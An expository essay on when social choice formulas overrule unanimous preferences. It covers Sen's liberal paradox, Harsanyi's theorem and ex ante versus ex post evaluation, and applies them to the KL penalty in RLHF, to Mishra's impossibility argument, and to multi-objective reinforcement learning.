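Suppose the landlord owns two houses. At one, the tenants built the garden themselves, and he ranks plans by the sum of their utilities. At the other, he uses leximin. Neither formula ever overrules a preference that both tenants in a house share, so his overall method satisfies the Pareto principle. But it breaks the second restriction, because his choice of formula depends on who built the garden, which is not a fact about utility.

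In their reply, Kaplow and Shavell (2004) agree with this but call it irrelevant to their purpose, because the principles they oppose tell a society to look beyond utilities in its own decisions. Someone who thinks that punishments should fit crimes would not be satisfied if every society ignored that fit in its own decisions and societies differed only in their formulas. Kaplow and Shavell add that they find the disputed assumptions compelling anyway.

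The reply is right about the principles it names, and the critics are right that the title overstates what the theorem proves. For a designer, it matters whether a moral consideration enters through the weights or as a separate term. A landlord who gives Ana twice Ben's weight because she planted the trees uses non-utility information, but if the weights are fixed and positive, he never overrules a preference they share. Kaplow and Shavell accept rankings like this, and their example, which Chang quotes, is giving more to Joe because he is tall. The landlord can overrule both neighbours if the weights vary with the option. Suppose both get weight 1 under a plan that keeps a promise and 0.9 under a plan that breaks it. Utilities of (5, 5) with the promise kept then score 10, and (5.4, 5.4) with the promise broken score 9.72, so the plan both neighbours like less ranks higher.

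Hockett (2007), in *The Impossibility of a Prescriptive Paretian*, argues that anyone who recommends a policy applies some principle about whose preferences should count, and so rejects the contrary principles that other people hold. Hockett infers that a function of preferences alone can describe an allocation but cannot recommend one, and that functions used for recommendations must be built without regard to any Pareto principle. The conflict with the weak Pareto principle seems to depend on which preferences count, though. If the recommender belongs to the society and their principles count among its preferences, no preference against those principles can be unanimous.

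### The penalty for departing from a starting model

Kaplow and Shavell wrote about law and public policy, and the application of their theorem to AI training that follows is not theirs. RLHF usually maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which is the language model as it was before this stage of training. The penalty is a weight w multiplied by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. For each response, take the logarithm of its new probability divided by its starting probability, and then average over the responses that the trained model gives. The objective is

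expected reward − w × average of ln(new probability / starting probability)

Consider a prompt with only two possible responses. The starting model gives x with probability 0.99 and y with probability 0.01. Several reward models score the responses, and every one of them scores y one point above x, so their average does too. If p is the trained model's probability of giving y, and x counts as zero reward, the objective is

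p − w × [p ln(p/0.01) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/0.99)]

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best value of p:

p/(1 − p) = (0.01/0.99) × e^(1/w)

Training multiplies the odds of y, which start at 1 to 99, by e^(1/w). This factor is about 2.72 when the weight w is 1 and about 22,000 when w is 0.1.

| Penalty weight w | Probability of y after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 6.9% |
| 0.2 | 60.0% |
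| 0.1 | 99.6% |

At a weight of 1, the optimal policy still gives x about 97% of the time, although every reward model prefers y. This policy is dominated, because always giving y would earn an expected reward of 1 from every reward model, compared with 0.027. But the objective scores "always y" at 1 − ln 100, or about −3.6, and the optimal policy at about 0.017. Training increases the probability of y, as every reward model favours, but only to about 2.7%. In this example, any weight above about 0.22 fails even the looser definition of efficiency in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, which allows equal probabilities.

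To illustrate the theorem, suppose every reward model also gives one point to a third response, z, which has a starting probability of only 0.0001. "Always y" and "always z" are then equally good according to every reward model, but with a weight of 1 the objective is −3.6 for "always y" and −8.2 for "always z". If every reward model gives z a tenth of a point more, z becomes better than y according to all of them, but "always z" still scores only about −8.1.

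Designers accept the penalty mainly to guard against overoptimisation. Reward models are least reliable on unfamiliar text, and they can share errors there, so even their agreement is weak evidence that a response is good. The penalty also preserves fluent language and some variety, since without it the best policy would always give whichever response scores highest.

At a weight of 1, the formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, which updates a prior probability using new evidence. If a hypothesis has a prior probability of 1% and the evidence is 2.72 times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false, its probability rises to 2.7%. A designer who treats the starting model as a prior can therefore see the result as a reasonable response to modest evidence.

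This reading works only if a response's rarity is a sign that something is wrong with it. A starting model's probabilities reflect how often people write something, and a clear, correct answer may be rare because few people write that way. The defence is also weaker if the reward models were trained on many comparisons of responses like y, because their agreement is then good evidence that y is better. If the components represent different groups of users, and all the groups have seen both responses and prefer y, then the penalty overrides their preference in order to keep the new model similar to an earlier one. Caution about y may still be justified, but only by something the groups overlooked.

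The protection also weakens if the developer trains in rounds and uses each result as the next starting model. Each round with a weight of 1 multiplies the odds of y by 2.72. After five rounds, y is more likely than x, and after ten its probability is 99.6%, the same as after one round with a weight of 0.1. A penalty measured against a moving starting point limits the change in each round but not the total change.

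### Sen's liberal paradox

Individual rights can also lead to one outcome when everyone prefers another. *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen, 1970) starts from the common objection that majority decisions are illiberal. For example, you should be free to have pink walls in your house even if most of your neighbours prefer white. The paper proves that even a very limited freedom of this kind can conflict with the weak Pareto principle.

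Sen's best-known example involves one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two people, one prudish and one lewd. The prude would most like nobody to read the book, but would rather read it than let the lewd person enjoy it. The lewd person would like to read it, but would rather have the prude suffer through it.

| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads | Prude reads | Lewd reads |
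| Lewd | Prude reads | Lewd reads | Nobody reads |

Suppose each person has the right to decide whether to read the book. The prude decides between "prude reads" and "nobody reads", and prefers that nobody read. The lewd person decides between "lewd reads" and "nobody reads", and prefers to read. Respecting both rights puts "lewd reads" above "nobody reads" and "nobody reads" above "prude reads", so "lewd reads" is the outcome. But both people prefer "prude reads" to "lewd reads". If the Pareto principle also applies, each of the three options ranks below another, so there is no best option.

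Sen's theorem generalises this to any method of choosing from a set of options that works for every possible combination of preferences. *Minimal liberalism* requires that at least two people each have some pair of options over which their own preference is decisive, so that whichever they like less is never chosen. No such method can satisfy both this requirement and the weak Pareto principle. Unlike Arrow's theorem, Sen's does not require the social ranking to be transitive or to rank each pair of options without regard to the others.

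Sen concluded that the Pareto principle should not apply universally, partly because welfarism ignores why people want things. In another of his examples, recounted by Chang, a government can either tax a rich person to help a poor one or let the poor person torture the rich one. Each person is exactly as well off under either option, so a welfarist has to rank the two equally. By Kaplow and Shavell's argument, a continuous objective that ranks the tax above the torture must also rank the tax above torture plus a small payment to both people, which both would prefer to the tax. A defender of such an objective has to hold that the victim's preference does not make the torture acceptable.

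### Three replies to Sen

In 1974 Allan Gibbard proposed that people should be able to waive their rights. In the book example, the prude and the lewd person could sign a contract under which only the prude reads the book. Both prefer this to "lewd reads", so both would sign, and the outcome would no longer go against a unanimous preference. Chang reports that Russell Hardin and Brian Barry defended a similar position, arguing that liberalism protects people against unwanted interference but does not forbid them to trade.

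One of Sen's several answers was that the contract would be hard to enforce, because the lewd person could not be sure that the prude really read the book. Chang grants this but says it affects only whether the parties can reach the better outcome, not which outcome is better. That is a fair answer about the ranking, but it is less helpful for designing a system of rights, since an unenforceable contract leaves both parties with "lewd reads".

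Sen also objected that Gibbard's solution always sacrifices personal rights to satisfy preferences about other people's lives. Chang replies that each person makes this sacrifice voluntarily. The prude wants not to read the book but wants more strongly to keep it from the lewd person, and it is the prude who ranks these wishes.

A third answer was that one of the two might refuse to sign the contract out of respect for the other's liberty. If so, they don't both prefer "prude reads" once all their reasons count, and Chang sees no violation. Sen maintained that both might still be happier under the contract, so refusing it would still conflict with a Pareto principle defined by happiness. Sen and Chang then disagree about how to define utility. Chang's case seems stronger here, because someone who refuses a pleasure on principle is not obviously harmed by the rule that lets them refuse it.

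Waivable rights do have the drawback that Kaplow and Shavell complained about. The prude agrees to read the book only to stop the lewd person from reading it. If the lewd person couldn't read it anyway, say because it was in a foreign language, the prude would have no reason to agree, and nobody would read it. The choice between "prude reads" and "nobody reads" thus depends on whether a third option, "lewd person reads", is available. Chang accepts this and thinks it reasonable, since whether someone waives a right naturally depends on what would happen otherwise. This seems correct for the two people in the example, and it makes independence look less like a requirement of logic than Kaplow and Shavell suggested.

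Robert Nozick rejected the idea that rights rank social states. On his account, people exercise their rights as they choose, and this fixes some features of the world. A social ranking can then be used to choose among the remaining possibilities, "if there are any choices left to make!" This removes the cycle, because if the lewd person decides to read and the prude decides not to, "lewd reads" is the only possibility left. But both people still prefer "prude reads". Nozick's account therefore avoids the contradiction by accepting the unanimity violation, unless the two people use their freedom to make a contract, which is Gibbard's solution.

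A third approach discounts meddlesome preferences, meaning preferences about what other people do with their own lives. Chang discusses several such proposals, including one by the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. The approach is appealing in cases like one Bernard Williams imagined, in which a large, prejudiced majority finds the mere presence of a small minority disagreeable. Williams observed that a utilitarian calculation might favour removing the minority. That result disappears if the majority's prejudice doesn't count.

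If we ignore meddlesome preferences in Sen's example, the prude prefers not to read the book and the lewd person prefers to read it. "Lewd reads" is then best for both and matches their rights. But both actually prefer "prude reads" to "lewd reads", so an objective that counts only personal preferences violates unanimity as usually defined. Redefining the Pareto principle to cover only personal preferences would remove the conflict, but the principle would then no longer guarantee respect for what people want all things considered.

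Chang holds that meddlesome preferences should not count when satisfying them would harm someone who objects, but that they may decide a matter on which everyone agrees. This rule treats Williams's example and Sen's differently, as it should, because the minority in Williams's example would never agree to its own removal. But someone must judge which preferences are meddlesome, and that is harder outside textbook examples. A parent's wish that other parents vaccinate their children, for instance, concerns both other people's choices and the parent's own family.

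Sen pointed out a less demanding way to avoid the conflict. If at least one person respects everyone's rights and wants that attitude to count, the preference for an illiberal outcome is not unanimous. The theorem still holds, because it covers all possible combinations of preferences, but this suggests that the conflict will be rare in a large and varied population.

### Mishra's argument about AI trained on human feedback

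Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applies Sen's theorem to RLHF. The raters who compare a model's responses replace Sen's citizens, and the responses replace social states. Mishra concludes that "universal AI alignment using RLHF is impossible", because a democratic training process cannot respect the private ethical preferences of more than one rater.

The paper illustrates this with three statements that a model might make about a political party, called X.

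- Output 1: X is fascist.
- Output 2: X is not fascist.
- Output 3: X has a complicated agenda that fits neither description.

Rater A ranks three outputs in the order 3, 1, 2, from best to worst, and rater B ranks them 2, 3, 1. Mishra lets one rater decide between outputs 1 and 3, which puts 3 above 1, and lets B decide between 2 and 3, which puts 2 above 3. The paper describes the result as inconsistent with the Pareto principle.

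These rankings produce no inconsistency. The only preference the raters share is for output 3 over output 1, and the rights lead to the same ranking of that pair. The full order is 2, then 3, then 1. Output 2 is B's favourite, so no other output is better for both raters.

The example would be a genuine paradox only if B ranked the outputs 1, 2, 3. B's right would still put 2 above 3, and A's right would put 3 above 1, but both raters would now prefer 1 to 2. The three outputs would then correspond to Sen's three options, with output 1 in the place of "prude reads". However, Mishra describes B as strongly opposed to the claim that X is fascist, and this ranking makes that claim B's first choice. B would need some other motive, such as enjoying A's discomfort at having to take a side.

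The theorem doesn't depend on the example, so the mistake can be fixed. A more serious problem is that the raters may not have the rights the argument assumes. Sen's rights cover choices between options that differ only in something private to one person, such as the colour of their walls. A shared model's statement about a political party is not private to either rater, because every user may receive it. Refusing to let B decide what the model tells everyone therefore does not violate B's liberty in Sen's sense.

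Private choices do arise when a model can treat users differently. Mishra mentions a student who would prefer a classroom assistant to avoid language that the student considers racist. A personalised assistant can satisfy that student without affecting others. Sen's conflict returns only if users also have certain preferences about other people's assistants. Suppose one user dislikes crude jokes but would accept them from their own assistant to keep them out of a second user's. The second user enjoys crude jokes but would enjoy the first user's embarrassment more. If only one of the two assistants can have the feature, letting each user decide about their own gives it to the second user, although both would prefer the first to have it. Many people care what chatbots tell others, for example about politics or medicine, but few would choose to receive material they object to in order to keep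 it from others.

Mishra also overstates how often the conflict occurs. Sen's theorem implies that every method fails for at least one combination of preferences, but not necessarily one that people actually have. It therefore cannot support the claim that any RLHF-trained system "will be misaligned with every user in some dimension". It does imply that, whatever users want, a developer cannot guarantee both that two or more of them control their private settings and that the system never goes against a unanimous preference.

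Mishra recommends that developers disclose how they combine raters' judgements, and that they build models for particular groups with explicitly stated preferences. Disclosure is sensible whether or not the theorem applies, because different ways of combining the same judgements can produce different models. Separate models also make sense for private matters, because one group can then choose without changing the others' models. But Sen's conflict remains if the groups have strong preferences about each other's models.

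Gibbard's solution is harder to use here than in the book example. Raters usually work separately and compare responses one pair at a time, so they cannot bargain. A developer with everyone's full rankings could work out which trades they would accept and impose the result. Each user would then lose control over a private choice without having agreed to it, and Gibbard's outcome was acceptable to liberals because of that agreement.

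## Shared risks: judging expected utilities or final outcomes

A monotone formula never overrules people who agree about options with known results. When the results depend on chance, it can overrule them, depending on how the planner applies it. In *ex ante* evaluation, the planner applies the formula to each person's expected utility (the average of the utilities they might get, weighted by probability). In *ex post* evaluation, the planner applies the formula to the utilities in each possible outcome and then averages the scores, again weighted by probability. A weighted sum gives the same answer either way. With other formulas the answers can differ, and a planner who evaluates ex post may reject a gamble that everyone wants to take.

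Suppose throughout that people agree on the probabilities, as they do about a fair coin. Disagreement about probabilities causes a separate kind of violation.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi explained in 1955 why weighted sums are special. His theorem, from *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, concerns lotteries, meaning options whose possible results have known probabilities. It has three premises:

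1. Each person's preferences over lotteries follow expected utility theory.
2. The planner's ranking of lotteries follows it too.
3. The planner respects unanimous preferences over lotteries.

It follows that the planner's utility function is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, plus a constant.

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) sets out the four axioms of expected utility theory. A ranking of lotteries must cover every pair and be transitive. Mixing the same chance of a third lottery into two others must not change which of the two is better (independence). And if one lottery is better than a second, which is better than a third, some mixtures of the best and worst must be better than the middle one and others worse (continuity). Anyone who meets these conditions ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function, and their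 choices between lotteries determine its scale. If Ana is indifferent between a strawberry and an even chance of a banana or a coconut, the strawberry's utility is halfway between the other two.

The argument below follows Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's proof of the theorem for two people, which uses very little mathematics. Let each person's worst outcome have a utility of 0 and their best a utility of 1. Let W(a, b) be the planner's utility when Ana's utility is a and Ben's is b, with W(0, 0) = 0.

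1. Compare two lotteries on a fair coin. One leads to (a, b) or (0, 0), and the other to (a, 0) or (0, b). Ana has an even chance of a or 0 in both, and Ben has an even chance of b or 0 in both. Both people are indifferent, so the planner must be indifferent too. This gives W(a, b) = W(a, 0) + W(0, b).
2. Ana is indifferent between getting a for sure and getting 1 with probability a and 0 otherwise. If Ben gets 0 in either case, he is indifferent as well. So W(a, 0) = a × W(1, 0), and by the same reasoning W(0, b) = b × W(0, 1).
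3. Therefore W(a, b) is Ana's utility times one fixed weight plus Ben's utility times another.

Someone who dislikes inequality will object to step 1. The first lottery gives Ana and Ben good or bad luck together, while the second guarantees that one of them gets nothing. Each looks only at their own chances, so neither cares about this difference, and a planner who respects their indifference can't care about it either.

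Harsanyi's 1955 premise covered only cases where everyone is indifferent, though Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that he suggested the stronger version in a footnote. This premise alone allows negative weights. The weak Pareto principle rules these out and requires at least one positive weight, if everyone agrees about some pair of outcomes. The strong principle makes every weight positive if the planner can change each person's utility without affecting the others.

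Harsanyi took the theorem as support for utilitarianism. *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* (Mongin and Pivato, 2018) traces the long dispute that Sen began over this claim. One common objection is that numbers derived from choices between gambles may not measure how well off people are. This objection matters for ethics, but it doesn't affect the theorem's use here, which is to identify the objectives that respect unanimous preferences over lotteries.

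Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, extend the result to people who are unsure of their own tastes. Each person has a set of utility functions and prefers one lottery to another only if all their functions agree. The planner has such a set too. One of their conditions, Non-Reversal, is close to a ban on unanimity violations. If everyone prefers one lottery to another, the planner must not rank the second at least as high as the first. Under some technical assumptions, a planner meets this condition exactly when at least one of the planner's utility functions is a weighted sum of one function from each person, with no negative weights and at least one positive weight. When everyone has a single utility function, this reduces to Harsanyi's conclusion.

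### A curved formula can be more cautious than everyone it serves

The theorem implies that any other formula, used ex post, overrules a unanimous preference over some pair of lotteries. Suppose a planner adds the square roots of the utilities. The square root rises more slowly as utility grows, so the formula favours equal distributions. Ana and Ben can either have a utility of 4 each for sure or take a fair coin toss that gives them both 9 or both 0.

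| Option | Each person's expected utility | Expected sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|
| 4 each for sure | 4 | 4 |
| Both get 9 or both get 0 | 4.5 | 3 |

Ana and Ben both prefer the gamble, but the planner chooses the sure thing because the square root makes the planner more averse to risk than either of them. Inequality cannot explain the choice, since Ana and Ben are equal in every outcome. Fleurbaey calls this violation "extreme and hard to justify" in *Assessing risky social situations* (2009; published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2010).

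Kurata and Nakamura prove one of their theorems with a geometric method that also explains where such examples come from. If the planner's function isn't a weighted sum, a plane separates it from all the weighted sums and assigns a number to each outcome. Raising the probability of outcomes with high numbers and lowering the probability of the others benefits everyone but lowers the planner's objective. In the example, the numbers 1, −2 and 1 work for (0, 0), (4, 4) and (9, 9). Multiplying them by each person's utilities and adding gives 0 − 8 + 9 = 1, a gain, while the planner's scores give 0 − 8 + 6 = −2, a loss. Both people therefore prefer to take probability away from the middle outcome and split it equally between the other two, even though this lowers the objective.

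Whether this is a violation depends on what the numbers measure. If 4 and 9 are amounts of money, and Ana and Ben each value money by its square root, both prefer 4 for sure and the planner agrees. The violation occurs if the numbers already include people's attitudes to risk, because the planner then applies the curve a second time. A designer who applies a curved formula from a textbook on income distribution to expected-utility numbers is liable to make this mistake.

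Fleurbaey's remedy is to undo the curve after averaging. For each outcome, the planner finds the *equally distributed equivalent*, the level of utility that would be just as good if everyone had it. With square roots, this is the square of the average root. For (9, 9) it is 9 and for (0, 0) it is 0, so the shared gamble scores 4.5 and beats 4. Fleurbaey proves that a planner must rank prospects by the expected value of this quantity if they meet three requirements:

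- They respect unanimity about known outcomes.
- They respect unanimity about risks in which everyone always ends up equally well off.
- They never rank one prospect above another if it is certain to turn out worse.

Fleurbaey suggests that people favor extra caution about risks shared by a whole population because they worry about what a catastrophe would do to later generations. A planner who counts those generations among the people affected has already allowed for that harm.

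### A gamble with a winner and a loser

Undoing the curve does not remove every violation. Suppose a fair coin gives 10 to one neighbour and 0 to the other, and the alternative is 4 each for sure. Both neighbours prefer the coin because each expects 5 from it. With square roots, the equally distributed equivalent of (10, 0) is 2.5, so a planner like Fleurbaey's still chooses 4 each. Other formulas also lead to 4 each if the planner applies them to outcomes, but to the coin if the planner applies them to expected utilities.

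| Formula | (4, 4) for sure | Coin, scored ex post | Coin, scored ex ante |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller utility (maximin) | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Sum of square roots | 4 | 3.16 | 4.47 |
| Mean minus 0.3 × gap | 4 | 2 | 5 |

The gap penalty in the last row is within the safe range for known outcomes, but it gives a weight of 0.8 to the worse-off person and 0.2 to the other, and the coin decides which person is which. Harsanyi's theorem requires each person's weight to stay the same whatever the outcome. Any gap penalty, however small, makes the objective reject some coin toss that both people want. With a penalty of 0.05, for example, the coin scores 4.5, so the planner would choose 4.6 each for sure even though both people prefer the coin.

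### Diamond's coin toss and the wish to toss again

The ex ante method avoids all these violations. It applies the formula to each person's expected utility, so if the formula is monotone, any option that maximises it is efficient in expected utilities. By Harsanyi's theorem, a planner who uses a curved formula this way must violate expected utility theory instead.

Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, a comment on Harsanyi's paper, gave the standard example. A planner can give an indivisible prize to Ana or toss a coin to decide whether Ana or Ben gets it. If the winner gets a utility of 4 and the loser gets 0, the total is 4 either way, so a utilitarian is indifferent. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives Ben a chance.

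The sum of square roots, applied to expected utilities, ranks the coin toss highest, as Diamond does. Giving the prize to Ana or to Ben scores 2, while tossing the coin gives each an expected utility of 2 and scores 2.83. This ranking breaks the independence axiom, which requires a lottery between two equally good options to be exactly as good as either one.

Now suppose Ana wins the coin toss. Before handing over the prize, the planner applies the formula again. Ana's expected utility is 4 and Ben's is 0, for a score of 2, while another toss would score 2.83. So the planner tosses again, and has the same reason to do so after every toss.

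Fleurbaey reports this objection from several earlier writers, along with Epstein and Segal's reply that the planner can compute expected utilities once, at the relevant time, and let later decisions depend on what has already happened. After one toss, Ben has had his chance, so nobody needs to toss again. This works, but someone must choose the relevant time, and a planner who takes over midway has to know the history before deciding anything.

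Another reply, which Fleurbaey credits to the philosopher John Broome, includes fairness in the description of the outcome. "Ben loses after a fair toss" is then a better outcome than "Ben loses without one". The planner can prefer the toss without breaking any axiom, and has no reason to repeat it once Ben has had his chance. The drawback is that the utilities must depend on how an outcome came about as well as what each person received.

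Fleurbaey finds a worse problem with ex ante evaluation. Suppose climate change will either help high latitudes and hurt low ones or do the reverse, and the distribution of well-being would be much worse than today's in both scenarios. If nobody's expected utility falls, an ex ante egalitarian considers the change harmless, despite knowing that they will judge the result a disaster either way. Similarly, in the neighbours' case, a planner who applies maximin to expected utilities chooses the coin toss, although either outcome is worse by maximin than the (4, 4) they gave up.

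### The case for overruling a unanimous wish to gamble

This certainty is the basis of the best-developed argument for overruling everyone. In *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012) imagine two children, Adam and Bill, who will go blind unless a stranger, Teresa, treats them. She can make only one of two medicines and must give it to both. The first leaves both children with a considerable visual impairment, which has a utility of 0.8. The second gives one child perfect sight (1) and leaves the other with a severe impairment (0.65), and each child is equally likely to get the better result. This risky medicine has an expected utility of 0.825 for each child, so a guardian concerned only with Adam would choose it, as would one concerned only with Bill.

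Teresa cares about the worse off, so if she knew that the risky medicine would cure Adam, she would choose 0.8 for both over 1 for Adam and 0.65 for Bill. She would make the same choice if she knew that it would cure Bill. So she knows what she would choose with full information, even though she doesn't have it. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argue that rationality requires her to make that choice, which overrules both guardians.

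They support this by questioning how much the guardians' agreement justifies. Suppose Teresa already knew that Bill would be the child left with severe impairment, but his guardian thought the odds were even. She could hardly justify the risky medicine to Bill by pointing out that his guardian had agreed to it. Nor could she if she didn't know but could easily have found out. In the original case nobody can find out, but she still knows that one of the two guardians would object if fully informed.

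Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve say the argument has a limited scope. When only Adam is at stake, or when both children will share the same fate, Teresa would choose the risky medicine if she knew it would work and the safe one if she knew it wouldn't. Because she doesn't know which is true, she can't tell what she would do with full information, and the principle gives her no reason to overrule anyone. The principle can therefore justify refusing the coin flip that gives 10 to one neighbour and 0 to the other, but not the square-root planner's refusal of the gamble in which both get 9 or both get 0.

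### Objections

The principle about full information does not favour equality by itself. A utilitarian in Teresa's position would prefer a total of 1.65 to a total of 1.6 whichever child was cured, so under the principle they should choose the risky medicine. The conflict with unanimity comes from combining the principle with Teresa's view that 0.8 for each child is better. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve defend that view by rejecting Harsanyi's device of asking what someone would choose if they had an equal chance of being either child. They think the device treats a sacrifice imposed on one person for another's benefit as if it were a trade-off within a single life.

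Diamond's concern with fairness also complicates the argument. If having had a fair chance matters in itself, Teresa must compare 0.8 each with an outcome in which one child is cured and the other had an equal chance of being cured. The second outcome might be better whichever child is cured. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve accept this and leave open whether fair chances matter in this way. Their principle still applies, but it no longer settles in advance which medicine Teresa should choose.

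The objection from autonomy seems stronger. Suppose Adam and Bill are adults who know the odds and both ask for the risky medicine. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve reply first that deferring to badly informed preferences may not promote autonomy. This is unconvincing, because people make most important decisions without knowing how they will turn out. If a well-informed patient wants an operation, a surgeon cannot justify refusing it on the grounds that neither of them knows the result. Their second reply is that autonomy covers only the choices a person has a right to make, and the medicine belongs to Teresa. This is better, but it depends on her being a stranger with her own resources.

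Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve concede that someone whom Adam and Bill had each appointed to look after their expected interests may well have good reason to do what both prefer. Their real example shows how this role can overlap with that of a public official. In 2009 the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended against routine mammograms every two years for women in their forties, judging that the expected drawbacks for each woman slightly outweighed the expected benefits. Routine screening would have helped the women who turned out to have undiagnosed cancer. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve accept that doctors shouldn't advise a woman to have a test that is bad for her in expectation, but they argue that public officials also have a duty to the worst off. In their view, officials could reasonably shift money from services with small benefits for everyone to make screening less burdensome, even if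 this slightly lowered each woman's expected utility.

Fleurbaey raises a more technical difficulty for his own approach. Suppose Ana and Ben can have 2 each, but Ana is offered a fair coin flip that would give her 4.01 or 0.01, while Ben keeps his 2 either way. Her expected payoff is 2.01, and she wants to accept. But a planner who averages the square-root version of the equally distributed equivalent over the two outcomes scores the gamble at about 1.75, against 2 for declining it, so the planner refuses.

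The full-information argument can't support this refusal. A planner who knew the outcome would let Ana gamble only if she were going to win. Ben's presence changes the answer although nothing happens to him, and so can the presence of anyone else whose utility is already fixed, including people who have died. If the planner left out the dead, the ranking of the same options would change with the date of the evaluation.

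Fleurbaey shows that no adjustment of the formula solves this. Suppose Ana and Ben can also share a gamble that gives both 2.99 or both 0.99. Each expects 1.99, so both prefer 2 for sure. If the planner respects that preference and also lets Ana take her own gamble, then her gamble ranks above 2 each, which ranks above the shared gamble. But a planner with the square-root formula prefers the shared gamble's result however the coin lands. When Ana would win, they prefer (2.99, 2.99) to (4.01, 2), and when she would lose, they prefer (0.99, 0.99) to (0.01, 2). The rankings contradict each other. Fleurbaey proves that a planner must use a weighted sum of utilities if they never rank a prospect above one that is certain to turn out better, and if they respect unanimous preferences within any subgroup that shares a risk while everyone else's utility is fixed.

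The definition of unanimity under risk is open to dispute. *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* argues that the principle is not completely defined, because a person's prospects can depend on how one describes that person. Ana and Ben each expect 5 from the coin that pays 10 or 0, but "the person who will lose the toss" expects 0. The paper favours a reading that it calls supervaluationist, a word philosophers generally use for views on which a claim counts as true only if it holds however one fills in the missing details. If "the person who will lose the toss" is an acceptable description, the coin is not better for everyone on such a reading, and refusing it would not violate the principle.

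### The same choice in multi-objective reinforcement learning

Designers of AI systems also make this choice, sometimes without noticing. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, an agent receives several rewards at each step, for example one for each user. The total of each reward over an episode (one complete run of the task) is its return. The designer uses a formula to combine the returns into a single number to maximise. Applying the formula to each episode's returns and then averaging the results gives the *expected scalarised return*, which is ex post evaluation. Averaging the returns across episodes first and then applying the formula gives the *scalarised expected return*, which is ex ante evaluation. The two are equal if the formula is a weighted sum.

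Suppose an agent divides a processor between Ana and Ben. One policy switches between their jobs, which wastes time, and gives each of them a return of 4 per episode. Another gives the whole processor to one of them, chosen at random at the start of each episode, so one gets 10 and the other gets 0. The random policy has expected returns of (5, 5), so it dominates the switching policy. Maximin agrees if the minimum is taken over expected returns, since this scalarised expected return is 5 for the random policy and 4 for the switching one. But if the minimum is taken in each episode and then averaged, the expected scalarised return is 0 for the random policy and 4 for the switching one. An agent that maximises this second quantity learns the dominated policy.

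Choosing a formula without maximin's ties doesn't prevent this. The generalised Gini function with weights of 0.7 on the lower return and 0.3 on the higher gives (10, 0) a score of 3 and (4, 4) a score of 4. An agent that maximises the average of this score over episodes therefore also chooses the switching policy. Maximising the expected score of a monotone formula does provide a weaker guarantee, which is that the agent won't choose a policy if another one gives every user a higher return however the random events turn out.

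Which order is right depends partly on how often the same people come back. If an episode is a single medical treatment, the loser never gets another turn, and the arguments about Teresa apply. If Ana and Ben use the processor for 1,000 episodes, the switching policy gives them 4,000 each. The random policy gives them about 5,000 each, with a standard deviation of about 158, so the chance that either gets less than 4,000 is negligible. Full information would then also favour the random policy. A designer who cares about final outcomes should apply the formula to each user's total over the whole period, since a single episode's return is not a final outcome here.

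Scoring each episode separately can also hide an inequality that builds up over time. Suppose Diamond's prize is awarded once per episode. Under maximin, an episode scores 0 whoever wins, so a policy that gives Ana the prize 1,000 times has the same expected scalarised return as one that tosses a coin each time. The scalarised expected return differs: it is 0 for the policy that always favours Ana and 2 for the coin.

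Both orders make learning harder than a weighted sum does. An agent that maximises the expected scalarised return must remember what each user has received so far in the episode, because the value of another unit for Ana depends on whether she is ahead. An agent that maximises the scalarised expected return has Diamond's problem. If it recalculates the objective midway using only future rewards, it may randomise again after the first draw has chosen a winner. The designer can prevent this by having the agent choose a complete policy at the start and follow it.

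A designer can also get the ex post order by accident. Training code usually estimates expected returns from a batch of episodes. If it averages the returns within each batch and then applies maximin, the random processor policy's average score depends on the batch size, because Ana and Ben rarely win equally often in a small sample. The score is 0 with one episode per batch and 3.125 with four. Both are below the switching policy's score of 4, so the agent would still learn the switching policy, even though it is dominated. The random policy scores higher only when the batch contains at least 16 episodes. With 16, its average score is about 4.02.

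## People who disagree about probabilities

The planners in the previous section agreed with everyone else about the probabilities, and a weighted sum of utilities never led them to overrule a unanimous preference. That guarantee no longer holds when people disagree about the probabilities.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, illustrate the problem with a duel that either of two gentlemen can call off. Each values winning at 1, dying at −5 and calling off the duel at 0, so he wants to fight only if he puts his chance of winning above 5/6. Suppose each puts it at 0.9. Each then expects 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 and prefers to fight. A planner who averages their beliefs and adds their utilities gives each man an even chance of winning. Whoever wins, the total is 1 − 5 = −4, so the planner forbids the duel.

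The two men cannot both be right, because their chances of winning would add up to 1.8. If they agreed on the probabilities, whatever those were, their expected utilities would add up to −4 and at least one of them would back out. They agree to the duel only because their disagreement about who is likely to win offsets their disagreement about who they want to win. Mongin (2015) calls this *spurious unanimity* in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, first presented in 1997. Gilboa and colleagues conclude from the example only that society should not use the men's agreement to justify the duel. They don't claim that society should stop it.

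### Why averaging beliefs clashes with unanimity

The planner's −4 combines four numbers, because averaging applies each man's beliefs to both men's utilities.

| | First man's expected utility | Second man's expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| By the first man's beliefs | 0.4 | −4.4 |
| By the second man's beliefs | −4.4 | 0.4 |

Multiplying the average belief by the sum of the utilities gives −4, half the total of the four cells. The men's preferences depend only on the two cells that contain 0.4, but the planner also counts what each man's beliefs imply for his opponent, and in a duel those values are strongly negative.

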